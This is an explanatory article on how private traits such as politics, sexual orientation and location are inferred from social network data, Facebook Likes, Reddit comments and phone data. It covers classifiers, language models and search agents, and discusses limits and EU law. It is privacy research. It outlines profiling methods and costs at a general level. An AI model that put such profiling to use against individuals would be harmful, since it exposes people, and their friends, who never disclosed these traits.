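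Users can limit what an attacker infers by hiding information. Someone who hid every group, film and friend would leave the attacker able to do little better than guess the most common value of the trait, but would also lose most of the site's usefulness. A friendship might still be visible on the friend's own list.

Before the Facebook work, Kantarcioglu had raised the separate question of whether a correct guess violates anyone's privacy. Methods like those in his doctoral thesis keep the original records secret and release only the result of the analysis. *When do data mining results violate privacy?*, a 2004 paper he wrote with Jiashun Jin and Chris Clifton, examines whether that result can itself be a breach. For example, a classifier may contain nobody's record, but its owner can use it to guess a private trait of anyone whose other details they know.

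### What Kantarcioglu has said

In his 2009 interview, *Prof Warns of Risks on Social Network Sites*, Kantarcioglu described social network data as both useful and dangerous. City planners could use it to decide where to put health clinics, but he warned that a birth date and home town could give away up to five of the nine digits of an American's Social Security number, which would help an identity thief. He also thought companies would eventually combine Facebook data with credit card purchases and locations, though he knew of nobody who was combining it all yet.

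Kantarcioglu advised people to post as little as possible, use their privacy settings and ask themselves, "Would I have a problem if everyone were to see this?" His group's results show that this question can miss privacy risks. Most people would happily let everyone see their favourite film, but a classifier might use it to predict their politics. The advice to post less is safer because users don't need to know which details are revealing.

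The group's 2016 book puts more emphasis on user control. Thuraisingham and colleagues warn that an adversary can infer "highly private attributes" from what people post publicly. They consider epidemiology and counter-terrorism widely accepted uses of network data, but note that its use in marketing has worried many users. In response, Thuraisingham and colleagues propose a framework that gives users far more control over access to their information. Such controls would reduce the evidence about each user but would not erase the patterns a company had already learned from other people's data.

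Kantarcioglu is now a professor at Virginia Tech and a faculty associate at Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, according to *Murat Kantarcioglu*, a profile from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His stated aim is much the same as in 2009. In WorldatWork's *Murat Kantarcioglu*, a profile for a 2026 conference, he writes that he wants to extract useful information from any data "without sacrificing privacy or security", and that he has recently focused on security, accountability and privacy in machine learning.

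### Predicting traits from Facebook Likes

Later researchers predicted many traits besides politics. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and other items they had publicly endorsed. They built a table showing which of 55,814 Likes each person had. They compressed each person's row into at most 100 numbers that captured broad patterns of taste, and used logistic regression to predict traits such as gender from those numbers.

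The model scored 95% at distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. It scored only 60% at telling whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21.

A score of 88% means that, given a randomly chosen gay man and a randomly chosen straight man, the model picks out the gay man 88% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. These scores differ from ordinary accuracy, so one can't compare the 85% with the Dallas group's 80%.

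A real attacker isn't given such pairs. Only 4.3% of the men in the study counted as gay, based on the "Interested in" field of their profiles. Suppose a model with a score of about 88% flags 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men as gay. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so about 85% of the men it flagged would be straight.

The study also shows that a classifier can learn something about a trait when fewer than a thousand people disclose it. 856 volunteers said whether they took drugs, and 766 said whether their parents had stayed together. The predictions were fairly weak but better than chance, and an attacker could apply the same model to any user whose Likes were visible.

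Avoiding obvious clues would not have protected people much. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay groups. The model relied mostly on Likes for popular things, such as Britney Spears, that each revealed a little.

Gong and Liu's 2016 paper *You are Who You Know and How You Behave* describes an attack that uses information about both people's friends and their behaviour, such as the apps they have reviewed. In a data set of 1.1 million users, the attack correctly inferred where 57% of users had lived. The success rate rose above 90% when the attacker targeted only the half of users he was most confident about.

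### Reading traits from ordinary posts

These attackers all needed labelled examples of each trait they wanted to predict, and data in a regular form, such as lists of friends or Likes. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and write language, removed both requirements.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether nine language models could infer eight traits from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one of their examples, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred from the term that the commenter lived there.

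The attacker did not have to crawl the network or assemble a training set of Melbourne residents. Other people's disclosures still mattered, because the model had learned about hook turns from what people had written. Those people were only discussing traffic, and could hardly have known that their writing would help someone locate a stranger.

GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy varied considerably by trait:

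| Trait | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Staab and colleagues estimated that the models could infer personal traits at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. Removing explicit clues gave limited protection. GPT-4 still inferred about 55% of locations correctly after a commercial tool had deleted places, names, dates and similar details from the comments.

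The accuracy figures probably overstate the risk to a typical Reddit user. The researchers didn't know the users' true traits, so they read the comments and recorded whatever they could work out. They tested the models only on answers they were at least quite certain of, which came to about two of the eight traits per user. A model would presumably do worse on the traits that careful readers could not determine. The researchers had also chosen comments from forums likely to contain personal information.

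In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) could check the answers more reliably for 208 other Reddit users, who had stated their age or sex in the labels beside their usernames. The researchers removed comments that gave the answer directly, then gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, all of each user's remaining comments at once. It inferred age and sex with 92.1% success. It failed on seven users whose combined comments were too long for it to process.

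Khan and colleagues' own program was less accurate, at 84.6%, but it identified the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a user's posts. Given only those posts, the model was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. Editing a few posts could therefore make a user harder to profile, but the remaining posts probably contain useful evidence too.

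Language models also let people without technical skills make such inferences, whereas the attacker in the Dallas group's scenario was a corporation with a data mining team. *Position* (2025), a paper on neglected privacy risks, describes a trend in April 2025 in which people uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the locations. Only 5.8% of the published research that the paper reviewed dealt with this kind of inference.

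### Agents that gather their own evidence

An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search over many steps, can also find the data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested this on 30 computer science researchers who had consented. Given only each person's name and affiliation, their agent, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct. Human experts found about 15, all correct, in roughly the same time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the agent cost under $3 per person.

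This comes close to the combining of sources that Kantarcioglu had predicted. It also gives people even less control, since universities, employers and community groups publish information about them for their own purposes and may be unwilling to delete it. However, academics were unusually easy targets because they have extensive public records. Many of the facts were already public, so collecting them required no inference.

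Combining scattered clues is harder than finding stated facts. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) tested a language model on the social media profiles of 14 participants. The model found 96.6% of the facts stated in the profiles, and 97.9% of the facts it reported were correct. It was less reliable when it had to combine several entries to infer a trait, such as the direction of someone's career.

In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this harder task on 50 invented users with 500 posts containing text and images. Of the private attributes the posts gave away, 63.4% emerged only when the reader connected several posts. The researchers planted these clues, so the percentage does not show how often real users reveal themselves this way.

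They scored each attack by how much it exposed:

exposure = Σ(*g* × *s*) / Σ*s*

For each attribute, *g* ranges from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully specific one, and *s* is the attribute's sensitivity, from 1 to 5. Finding someone's city therefore counts for less than finding their address. The best agent scored 0.55 and a simpler one 0.44, so both missed much of the available information.

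In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) were able to ask people whether the guesses about them were right. Their app collected contacts, calendar entries, the current location and ten photos from each of 465 volunteers' phones. Language models then produced five inferences about each person. The volunteers rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 30.9% inaccurate to some degree.

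The system looked for sensitive and specific facts, such as medical diagnoses, so being right even half the time is worrying. About a quarter of the inferences concerned the user "or someone close to them". A person who lets an app read their contacts and calendar may therefore also expose friends and relatives who never agreed to it.

Radway and colleagues used modest computing power and openly available models, and they expect large companies to do better. Much stronger models now exist, so an attacker today could probably infer private traits more accurately than these studies did.

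### Why the threat has limits

A pattern that holds for a group can be wrong about a particular member. One of Radway and colleagues' models inferred that a user was probably a Democrat partly from how the neighbourhood voted. That inference may be reasonable, but it is wrong for every Republican who lives there.

The accuracy of political predictions also depends heavily on whom researchers test. The main methods surveyed in *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) had reported accuracies from 66% to 97%. One method's accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 97.2% and was highest for people who followed politicians. Another method was right less than half the time when it had to distinguish left, right and centre. These results support the objection that the 2009 test was too easy because it excluded moderates and people who kept their politics private.

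Some kinds of data are also harder for outsiders to get now than when the Dallas researchers collected theirs. By 2023, Pelrine and colleagues expected some Twitter data to become inaccessible or more expensive to collect. Such restrictions hinder an outsider who needs the friendship links of a whole network, but they do little to stop the platform, an app that has the user's permission, or someone who feeds a person's public posts to a language model.

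Inaccurate guesses can do harm too. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that used customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, then sent those customers offers. In some families, vouchers for baby products could put an unmarried woman in danger even if she was not pregnant.

### How the law treats inferred traits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Staab and colleagues note that this covers all the traits they studied, including location and income. The definition does not require the person to have disclosed the information, so an inference about a named user can qualify.

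The regulation has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also apply to data that reveal such traits indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which declarations naming a person's spouse or partner were published online. Readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from the partner's name. That deduction is close to certain, whereas a classifier's guess may be only 60% or 80% likely to be right. The court did not set a minimum probability for the rules to apply.
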